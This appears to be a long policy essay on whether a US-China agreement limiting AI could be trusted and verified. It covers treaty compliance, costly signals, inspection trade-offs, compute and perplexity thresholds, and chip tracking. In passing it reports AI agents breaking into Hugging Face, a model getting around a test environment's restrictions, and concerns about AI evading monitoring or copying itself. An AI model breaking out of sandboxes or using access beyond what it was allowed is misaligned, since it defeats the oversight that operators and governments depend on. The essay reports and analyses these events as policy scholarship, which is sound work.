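Political scientists and lawyers have argued about this problem since the 1990s. In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) rejected the idea that states break agreements whenever it suits them. They argued that many violations are not deliberate, because a treaty may be ambiguous, a government may lack the capacity to carry it out, or circumstances may change before it can. They recommended clarifying the rules, helping states that fall behind, and aiming for an acceptable overall level of compliance, since perfection is unrealistic. They also thought that nobody could measure how well states comply in general, and that "states usually comply" and "states cheat when it pays" are competing starting assumptions, which no list of cases can decide between.

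*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that compliance with treaties is generally high and formal enforcement is rare, but disputes the conclusion that enforcement matters little. States often write treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. Similarly, drivers will obey a speed limit without any police if it is set above the speed at which everyone already drives. The paper predicts that "deep" agreements, which require a large change in behavior, will need enforcement because the temptation to break them is larger.

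The history of arms control mostly supports them. As the political scientist Xinyuan Dai summarizes their evidence, fear of punishment helped Washington and Moscow comply with some of their arms agreements, even though these had no formal enforcement provisions.

When the United States and China reached their 2024 understanding that humans, not AI, decide on nuclear launches, neither had any known plan to do otherwise. Even if both comply for decades, that will be weak evidence of whether China would stay under a ceiling on training its best models, which would be a deep agreement for a country trying to catch up. Compliance with the terms the two presidents settled in September 2026 would also be weak evidence, because, as Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, those terms don't restrain AI development on either side and have no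 enforcement or verification.

Chayes and Chayes are still useful on honest misunderstanding. According to the American account of that summit, the two sides agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. According to the Chinese account, they "can continue their dialogue on AI". If an American official calls the channel and nobody answers, Washington may conclude that Beijing broke a promise, while Beijing may think it never fully accepted the idea. The November meeting in Shenzhen left similar room for confusion. jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that Trump announced an agreement with Xi on "joint guardrails", while China's published record of the meeting adds few details.

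### Washington's record, seen from Beijing

A Chinese adviser could list similar reasons to distrust the United States. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that he was leaving the ABM Treaty, because he wanted missile defenses it prohibited. President Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its limits. He left the INF Treaty in August 2019. Russia's banned missile gave him a good reason, but American officials also complained that the treaty stopped the United States from matching the missiles of China, which had never joined it.

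The United States left the ABM and INF treaties under their withdrawal clauses. Japan's exit in 1934 also followed its treaty's withdrawal clause, so anyone who counts that exit against Japan should count the other two against the United States. The Iran case is probably the most worrying for Beijing, because Iran lost the benefits of the deal while it was complying. Since then, as Perry World House recounts, the United States and Israel have tried to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force Iran to negotiate away its nuclear program.

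American elections add to the problem. The Senate never ratified the Iran deal, so Obama's successor could withdraw from it on his own. AI policy has been just as changeable. Dodge and Hochberg note that in May 2025 the Commerce Department scrapped a Biden-era rule on the spread of AI technology two days before it was to take effect. The US-China understandings on AI so far are statements by leaders, and a future president could abandon any of them. Some continuity does exist, however. Lonergan observes that the affirmation of human control over AI at the 2026 summit echoes what Biden and Xi agreed on nuclear weapons.

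Some Chinese distrust comes from feeling ignored. *How Can the U.S. Engage China in Arms Control?* (Arms Control Association, 2026), a feature on Chinese views, reports the complaint that Washington criticizes China for avoiding arms control talks but never took Chinese concerns seriously.

American reliability affects Chinese compliance. Suppose Beijing prefers mutual restraint but expects the next president to withdraw from the agreement. It might keep a secret team ready to resume the race. American intelligence would see this as preparation to cheat, and might recommend the withdrawal that Beijing feared.

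### Costly signals

*Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, examines how rivals can escape this kind of mistrust. It distinguishes states that would return cooperation from states that would exploit it. Both kinds will claim to be trustworthy, so the claim doesn't help tell them apart. A costly signal is an act that a trustworthy state would be willing to take but that would require an untrustworthy one to give up too much. Mikhail Gorbachev sent one in December 1988, when he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops and pull tank divisions out of Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. A leader who planned to attack Western Europe would have needed those divisions.

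Bayes' rule shows how much such an act should change an estimate. Let q be the probability, before the signal, that the rival is sincere. Let a be the chance that a sincere rival would send the signal, and b the chance that an insincere one would. After seeing the signal, the probability that the rival is sincere is

qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

The table applies this to a government that starts out 40 percent confident. The values of a and b are illustrative.

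| Signal from the rival | Sincere rival sends it (a) | Insincere rival sends it (b) | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech about shared dangers | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Safety rules for its own companies | 80% | 60% | 47% |
| Foreign testers admitted to its unreleased models | 30% | 3% | 87% |

The speech shouldn't change the estimate, because a rival would give it whether it planned to comply or to cheat. An action is evidence of compliance only if a rival that plans to comply is more likely to take it than one that plans to cheat, and even an expensive sacrifice can fail that test. For example, China could forbid its companies to publish the weights of their strongest models. The companies would lose customers, but a government planning to cheat could do this too, since it would still have the models for its own use. Admitting foreign testers would be harder for a cheating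 government, because they might find what it was hiding.

The third row also shows that the absence of a strong signal is weak evidence of insincerity. If the rival keeps the testers out, confidence falls only from 40 percent to about 32, because most sincere governments would keep them out too, for fear of espionage.

A sincere government may still cheat if it expects to be cheated, so Washington also has to signal that it intends to comply. A president can give an assurance with little effort, but getting two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty would take a great deal of political effort, so Beijing could reasonably give the treaty more weight.

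### What China's signals are worth

Americans who doubt China's intentions often point to the May 2024 talks in Geneva. Many sources repeat McGuire's account, in which American technical experts faced Chinese diplomats. R Street describes the Chinese delegates as non-technical officials from the Foreign Ministry, and *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) describes them as foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

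The claim that China sent only diplomats to the U.S.-PRC talks is too strong. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator in the Chinese delegation, along with the Foreign Ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The official Chinese record, which Geopolitechs translated, names the same bodies. A Foreign Ministry official did lead the delegation, and China did protest against American restrictions. The lists don't show how many engineers attended or who spoke.

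Even an entirely diplomatic delegation would be weak evidence that the rival intends to cheat, because the Foreign Ministry might simply have won a bureaucratic fight over who runs the talks. R Street criticizes Washington for having Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the American side in 2026, but few people would take that choice as proof that the United States intends to cheat.

Chinese military writing is more worrying, mainly because it suggests that China may refuse to sign. According to McGuire, leading strategists of the People's Liberation Army describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions to the United States. Such officers will advise against signing and, if overruled, may look for ways around the limits. But a government that regards arms control as a trap is more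 likely to stay out than to sign in bad faith. China's diplomats write differently about the subject. Lonergan quotes an official paper from 2021 acknowledging that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts.

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). In it, 青原 (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of slipping out of human control. 青原 warns that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival, and that no country can manage such risks alone. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, cited by jacquesthibs, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

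The language matters somewhat because party officials read *Qiushi* for guidance. Once they have read there that AI might threaten humanity, Beijing will find it a little harder to tell them that the danger is an American invention. But China gave up almost nothing by publishing the essay, and some readers take it as the journal's view, not a change of policy. The essay doesn't call for slower development either. It blames unnamed countries for damaging trust with rounds of export controls and recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Promises on those subjects would be easy to keep, so keeping them would reveal little about whether China would keep a hard one.

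An earlier article on *Qiushi*'s website shows how fear and propaganda can go together. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"; 钟言, 2026) treated the break-in as evidence that the risk is real and blamed America's market-led approach for neglecting safety. The author may believe all of it, but the argument is so convenient for Beijing that an insincere government would have published it too.

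China's domestic rules are somewhat better evidence. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces the concern to a safety framework published in September 2024, in which regulators wrote that a future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026, regulators issued guidelines asking developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior by AI agents. The first framework appeared two years before American lab leaders campaigned to slow frontier AI development, so Beijing probably didn't invent the concern in response to them. The rules also burden Chinese companies. But the party likes to control technology whatever it thinks of Washington, so the rules are better evidence of what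 it fears than of whether it keeps its promises.

### Does Beijing intend to cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg state flatly that China favors arms control on AI because "Beijing intends to cheat". They cite no official or document for this, but infer it from how China and other authoritarian states have behaved. They argue that the Communist Party can ignore at home the rules that American courts would enforce on American companies. They also say China has enjoyed the benefits of trade agreements while evading the obligations, much as Germany did with the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did with nuclear treaties. In their view, China has a motive to cheat because it is behind in AI and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up.

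The motive is real, and it is a good reason not to sign a limit that nobody can check. But the claim that China plans to sign a slowdown and break it fits recent events poorly, because a government with that plan should have welcomed American proposals for one. China rejected them, according to the headline of *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) says Beijing sees such calls as an attempt to hold China back. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that China wants a treaty on its own terms, through the World AI Cooperation Organization that it proposed in 2025. That would be a reason to read the terms carefully, but it doesn't show that China would break every agreement it signed.

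Other analysts think China's own fear of AI could make it comply, and the Center for American Progress rests its case on this self-interest. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* concedes that Beijing may use talks as cover for complaints about export controls, as critics expect, but adds that Beijing has become more attentive to the dangers as AI has advanced. In September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime, and warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

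Fear of American AI gives Beijing a reason to sign an agreement, but not necessarily to keep it. If Beijing trusts its own systems, its best outcome is for American labs to slow down while Chinese labs carry on. Some officials may well trust them. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a simple Chinese answer to a rogue AI, which is to pull the plug, black out the internet and arrest those responsible. A column in the same newspaper, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), suggests that Beijing's more immediate fear is of people using AI to tear society apart. A government with that fear might censor its chatbots heavily and still race to build stronger models.

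Compliance becomes much more attractive to Chinese leaders if they fear Chinese AI as well, and some evidence suggests that this fear is spreading. Singer points to the Shanghai AI Lab, which developed its own tests for extreme risks and got results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found similar to his company's. In August 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got around a British test environment's restrictions, so China can no longer treat escaping models as an American problem. Neither fact shows what Xi believes, and scientists' worries may not reach or persuade him.

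These motives suggest that Beijing's compliance would vary by term. Beijing would probably comply with an agreement to keep terrorists from making biological weapons with AI, since a pandemic would hurt China too and complying would require giving up little. It would probably be much less reliable about a secret ceiling on its own best models, at least while it is behind and believes it can control them.

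## Choosing a limit that can be checked without exposing secrets

If Beijing would keep some promises and break others, the choice of which activity to limit matters a lot. Ideally, both governments fear the activity, outsiders can distinguish it from what stays legal, and they can count it well enough to know when someone has exceeded the limit. Few AI activities meet all three conditions. Checking can also do harm, because an inspector who confirms that a rival is complying may learn how to attack it.

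### Why rivals so rarely limit their arms

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states refuse inspections because inspectors would see more than they need to check compliance. The paper starts from the fact that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, although rivals could in principle agree on the same balance of power for less money. The usual explanation for their failure to agree is fear of secret cheating, but with enough inspectors, each side could confirm the other's compliance without having to trust it.

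Their model has two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches it. In each period, the watching state either offers terms or gives up on bargaining and responds with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to start a secret weapons effort. Its choice depends on five quantities:

- k is the cost of the secret effort.
- λ is the chance that the effort succeeds in one period.
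- G is how much better off the state would be with the new weapon than if it were caught and punished.
- B is the benefit of the deal, which is the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance.
- τ is the chance that the watching state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded.

Leaving out the discount for future gains, the state complies if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]B ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. Cheating forfeits the reward if the effort succeeds, because the weapon then becomes obvious, or if it fails and the other side notices. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus the cost. Solving for τ gives the lowest chance of detection that will deter cheating:

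τ ≥ [λ(G − B) − k] / [(1 − λ)B].

Monitoring has to be closer when cheating could succeed sooner. Suppose B is 20, G is 60 and k is 2. If the secret effort has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, an 11 percent chance of detection is enough. If it has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance of detection must be at least 71 percent.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. They add a security requirement, which sets a maximum. Inspectors may learn where a country's forces are, how weak they are or how to overthrow its government. With enough access, the watching state would gain more by exploiting that information than by keeping the deal. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. In the example, if any monitoring that caught more than half of violations would also expose the host to attack, a requirement to catch 71 percent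 would rule out an agreement both sides wanted.

The model implies that the two states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would see an arms buildup begin and could respond just as it would have without a deal. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

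The evidence comes from three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of it. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military planes, so checking a limit on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

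Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that both concealed the programs and protected Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. If China refused to admit inspectors to an AI laboratory, its reasons would be similarly unclear.

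Negotiators can reduce the trade-off between verification and secrecy, as they did during the Cold War. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for the INF Treaty, then realized that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final treaty allowed inspections at far fewer places. At a Soviet missile factory, a sensor checked whether each departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

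The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. The trade-off didn't necessarily cause all of that arming, since other obstacles were present too. But the cases suggest that a negotiator should ask what else is in a building before asking to inspect it. Coe and Vaynman expect deals to be easier when a trusted third party does the inspecting, when sensors can check from a distance, and when both societies are fairly open. China's secrecy counts against an AI deal on the last point.

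### Where AI falls among dual-use technologies

Almost every military technology also has civilian uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that two features of this dual use determine how hard a technology is to limit. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more a close inspection reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

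Vaynman and Volpe applied this scheme to 24 weapons technologies and found the following pattern.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or no intrusive inspection |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern space weapons: almost no agreements |

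They call the bottom right corner a "dead zone", and AI in general belongs there. Dodge and Hochberg observe that a lawyer, a scammer and a biologist could all use the same model on the same day without changing anything an inspector could count. Businesses and armies also use AI for so many tasks that a thorough inspection would reveal much about both.

The historical record is less discouraging than the table suggests. Vaynman and Volpe studied only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and left out components and supporting technologies such as microprocessors. They say states have never agreed to limit those, but also had little to gain from doing so. So the record includes no real test of whether two rival states could limit a general-purpose technology that frightened them both.

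Narrower parts of AI also have better positions on the table. The largest training runs take place in a small number of huge data centers, so they are a little like nuclear technology. Outsiders can find the buildings but can't easily tell whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to run existing ones for customers. Inspectors could find out, but inspecting a frontier data center could expose a company's most valuable secrets, whereas inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces.

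A technology's position can also change. Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets once the superpowers put them in remote underground silos that looked nothing like civilian launch sites. Governments could try to create a similar distinction in AI deliberately, for instance by requiring companies to train new models and serve customers in separate data centers.

### Six candidates

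The table compares six activities that an agreement might limit.

| Activity | Do both sides fear it? | Can outsiders distinguish it? | Can they count it? | What would checking expose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launches | Yes | No | No | Nuclear command systems |
| AI help to terrorists with weapons | Yes | Mostly, by testing models | Partly | Little, for models already on sale |
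| Release of dangerous open-weight models | Partly | Yes, after release | Yes | Almost nothing, after release |
| Autonomous weapons | Partly | Rarely | Poorly | Military software and tactics |
| Very large training runs | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Model designs and training methods |
| Automated AI research | Unclear | Hardly | No agreed unit | A laboratory's best ideas |

Two governments can agree on a limit that neither can check, as the US and China did in 2024 when they agreed to keep a human in control of nuclear launches. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that neither government made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each wanted a human in control for its own reasons. They think other AI talks should work the same way, with each side sharing its methods for testing and controlling models instead of bargaining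 for limits. This avoids the problem of verification, but it can't stop a government from doing something it wants to do.

Keeping terrorists from using AI to make weapons is probably the best subject for an actual commitment. Both governments fear this use of AI, and each can test the other's public models by asking them for forbidden help. Dodge and Hochberg note that users can fairly easily get around the safeguards of every leading model, so a promise that models will never help would be broken immediately. A promise to meet an agreed standard of resistance to such attempts, measured with agreed tests, would be more realistic. The two sides would still have to decide how much to reveal in those tests, because a good set of questions about biological weapons is useful to someone building such a weapon.

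Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China, argue for starting with open-weight models. Anyone can download and examine one, so neither government needs to trust the other or admit inspectors. They also argue that an accident with a powerful open model would cause a public backlash in both countries. Their argument about verification has a gap, because outsiders can examine a model only after its release, when nobody can recall it. Preventing a dangerous release requires testing the model beforehand, which again risks exposing secrets.

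The two governments also share fewer interests than fears. Almost all of China's models are open, and China uses them to spread its technology at home and abroad. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold back its companies. Washington would be asking China to restrict open models while its own AI Action Plan encourages them. A shared testing standard for the few most dangerous open models looks more achievable than a ban.

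Limits on autonomous weapons are much harder to check. A drone that a soldier steers and one that picks its own targets can look identical, and a software update can turn one into the other. An inspector would have to read the software, which would also reveal how to defeat the drone.

Automated AI research, which Hendrycks and colleagues fear most, is the hardest of the six to define. Engineers at AI companies use the same coding agents for routine work and for inventing better training methods, and an inspector would have to read the results to tell the two apart. That leaves a cap on large training runs as the only strong limit on development with an obvious unit of measurement, and critics say the unit is a poor one.

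### The search for an equivalent of tonnage

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited warships by weight. The R Street Institute argues that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", because a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do, and a research program that complies with a treaty looks like one that violates it. Dodge and Hochberg call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap. They say countries compete over chips, talent, electricity and model weights, none of which is suited to inspections or ceilings.

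The usual reply is that chips and data centers are physical objects that people can count. Dodge and Hochberg partly concede this, because they want Washington to deny China those same chips. If officials can track chips well enough to keep them out of China, they might also track them well enough to enforce a ceiling on training. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that current tracking isn't good enough, and they give examples of smuggling. The ceiling also requires more information than an export ban, since someone has to know what a chip is doing as well as where it is.

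Tonnage wasn't a perfect measure either. Coe and Vaynman quote British naval officials who accepted that spies would miss small violations but were confident they would spot large ones. Navies also kept competing in ways the treaties didn't limit. A unit for AI can also be imperfect, as long as it makes large violations visible and tracks military power closely enough for the limit to meaningfully constrain that power.

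The number of operations used in training does fairly well on visibility. Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies have used widely, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. A training run of 10^26 operations, a threshold that lawmakers have often used, would then need

10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million days of work by one chip. A company could do it in 100 days with 29,000 chips. Hiding that many chips is difficult, though not impossible for a government.

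In December 2026, Anthropic published figures that weaken the link between how many operations are used to train a model and how capable it is. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that many recent gains came from better algorithms and that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss quite capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for regulating large developers.

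A treaty with a ceiling of 10^26 would therefore have allowed most of the year's Claude models. Lowering it to 10^25 would catch more of them but also make cheating easier, because a secret project would need only about 2,900 H100s for 100 days. The ceiling would also have to keep falling as algorithms improved. If they became three times as efficient each year, a run after two years could achieve as much as one that had used nine times the computation at the start.

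On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish their algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every data center large enough to use them. That assumption fails if smaller data centers can use them too. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable. Nesov guessed that even with the latest algorithms, matching the first version of Fable would still take about 10^26 operations.

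*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Many new algorithms help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In a hypothetical example, a technique makes a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. To the extent that this is typical, a cheater with few chips gains less from a stolen or published algorithm than the owner of a giant data center.

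Kaplan's figures weaken the case for ceilings on single training runs more than the case for ceilings on a country's total stock of chips. McCandlish still considers compute an essential foundation of AI research, and a country with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and fewer copies of its models, however efficient they are. But a ceiling on the total would also restrict hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses AI. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar years, when the great powers could have made their armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but that would have been absurdly disruptive. A ceiling on all advanced chips would be less extreme, though it would probably still do too much economic harm for governments that want AI to drive growth.

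### The perplexity proposal

A measure of what training achieves would avoid some of these problems, because it would register better algorithms as well as more chips. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one on November 22. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The test gives the model text it hasn't seen and records the probability it assigns to each token, a word or piece of a word, before seeing it. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the loss is

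L = −(1/N)(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N),

and perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Pachocki wants AI developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

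Loss has some advantages. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, says it has remained a good guide to progress while many other tests became obsolete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at the testing group METR who considers it much better than compute alone, since so much progress comes from using compute more efficiently. But no measure is ideal. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that AI capability has no scale like Celsius, on which each degree is the same amount of heat.

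Kaplan welcomed the proposal but listed three drawbacks, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. First, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. The figures for four OpenAI models show how much that can matter.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score for overall capability |
|---|---|---|
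| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. Under such a limit, companies would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

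Even honestly reported results can be hard to compare. Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 12. If one splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 15, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. A limit could avoid this by measuring loss per character on the same text.

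Deliberate deception would be a bigger problem between rival states. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to some of the text, but it could still be extremely capable. Anyone would notice that trick. To catch subtler ones, they want auditors to read the training code and data and try to bring out hidden abilities. They still favor the proposal for AI companies, because even a flawed standard would slow development somewhat and the companies could improve it later.

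Between the United States and China, those audits would face the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. An auditor who reads a laboratory's training code learns the algorithms behind much of its progress, and could take them back to the rival state. Inspectors can more easily count chips without learning such secrets, but chip counts are a worse guide to capability. A deal between the two countries would probably have to use chips as its main unit, with a generous margin for better algorithms, unless both sides found an auditor they trusted or a device that could report a model's score without revealing the model. Perplexity might be more useful within each country, where a government can audit its own companies.

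### Who has to be covered

Governments would sign the agreement, but private companies build most frontier AI. The US government's current arrangement for testing powerful models before release is voluntary. The government has strong powers over exports, which it used in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing them from the public. Those powers cover who may use a model or a chip, so a ceiling on training would probably need a new law. China could reasonably ask to see that law before accepting a similar ceiling. The agreement would also have to cover military and intelligence laboratories, or a government could move prohibited work into them.

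Third countries matter because Chinese companies can use chips that never enter China. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of more than 50 public tender documents, which found at least 11 Chinese organizations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. They also cite Singapore's prosecution of three men accused of lying about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips would end up. A limit that counted only chips on Chinese soil would miss both cases, so the limit should cover all chips that a country's companies own or rent, wherever the chips are.

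The other reason is that third countries could build dangerous models themselves. Since 2022, about 18 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to countries other than the United States and China, which is nearly twice China's share. American companies use some of it, but as the compute needed for a capable model falls, more countries will be able to train one. Because the two governments are so far ahead, they could begin alone and bring in others later. They have little to build on. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024, left China out, and MacCarthy and Schonander want the organization China proposed to stay separate from the bilateral talks.

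No agreement can supervise everyone who downloads an open model. China blocks Hugging Face, yet Chinese companies' models account for 41 percent of downloads from it, according to Loke and Casper. An agreement therefore has to require developers to test their models before publishing them, and it has to cover developers in third countries, or a banned model could be released there instead.

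## Would cheating be seen in time?

A limit on chips is useful only if each government would learn of a violation in time to respond. American officials argued for decades about how good verification has to be, and the test they settled on suits AI fairly well. Whether AI verification can pass that test depends mostly on how big a secret project would have to be.

### How good is good enough?

During the arms talks of the 1970s, the US government called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if it was highly confident of detecting any militarily significant violation in time to offset the danger. The Reagan administration found this standard too lax. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) explains that its officials thought the Soviet Union would break some terms even when it gained no military advantage, and that the United States would be harmed politically if it allowed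 this. They wanted "effective" verification, which would also detect smaller violations.

The two standards were much alike in practice. Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms negotiators, told senators in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". The Arms Control Association's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, which quotes him, notes that Secretary of State James Baker later added a requirement to detect patterns of marginal violations. For intelligence agencies, "high confidence" means catching 90 percent of violations, and "medium confidence" means catching half.

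An agreement can pass Nitze's test even if some cheating might go unseen. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* admitted that the Soviets might hide a banned missile somewhere on their territory. But they couldn't test hidden missiles, train troops to fire them or maintain bases for them without American intelligence noticing, so the missiles would have had little military value. A rival's goodwill isn't enough to pass the test, because the test concerns what the rival could get away with, whatever its leaders intend today.

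The CIA's reasoning only partly applies to AI. Engineers can test a secret model in the building where they trained it, and nobody outside would see anything like a missile flight. However, running millions of copies of a model takes many chips. A rival that hid only enough chips for training would have to use monitored ones to get the full economic or military benefit. It could still do a lot of damage with a few copies, for example by using them to find software flaws.

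Hawks thought even the stricter standard was wishful thinking. In the 1980s, the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that monitoring hadn't deterred the Soviets, who had developed the SS-25 missile in violation of the SALT II treaty, and that such violations were often militarily significant. By contrast, *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* (1985), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, concluded from nearly 40 years of arms control that timely detection of significant violations was the only workable standard, because a system that treats every violation as equally serious can't survive the political tension it creates. It also observed that people who argue about verification often actually disagree about whether to have arms control at all.

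For AI, the hardest part of Nitze's test is probably "in time". The response window runs from the start of a violation until a response can no longer restore one's position. Suppose it lasts 12 months. If Washington takes seven months to notice a secret project, two to confirm it and two to decide what to do, it has one month left to act. A method that was certain to expose the project, but only after 13 months, would fail the test.

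### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three problems. Inspectors have to follow new chips into monitored data centers, find existing chips that nobody has declared, and make sure monitored chips aren't doing anything prohibited.

The natural first step is for each government to declare its data centers, chips and large training runs, which it could do immediately. A declaration proves little by itself, because a cheater can leave a site off the list. But it makes any undeclared site a violation, so an inspector who finds one doesn't have to work out what the chips were computing.

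New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the necessary lithography machines. Inspectors could count chips at the factory and follow them through packaging and shipping to a data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors then count them again and install cameras to make sure none leave. This needs no new technology, but inspectors would need access, including to the Chinese factories that make Huawei's chips. The main ways to cheat are smuggling and diverting chips in transit. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now because it would have to be so large and complex.

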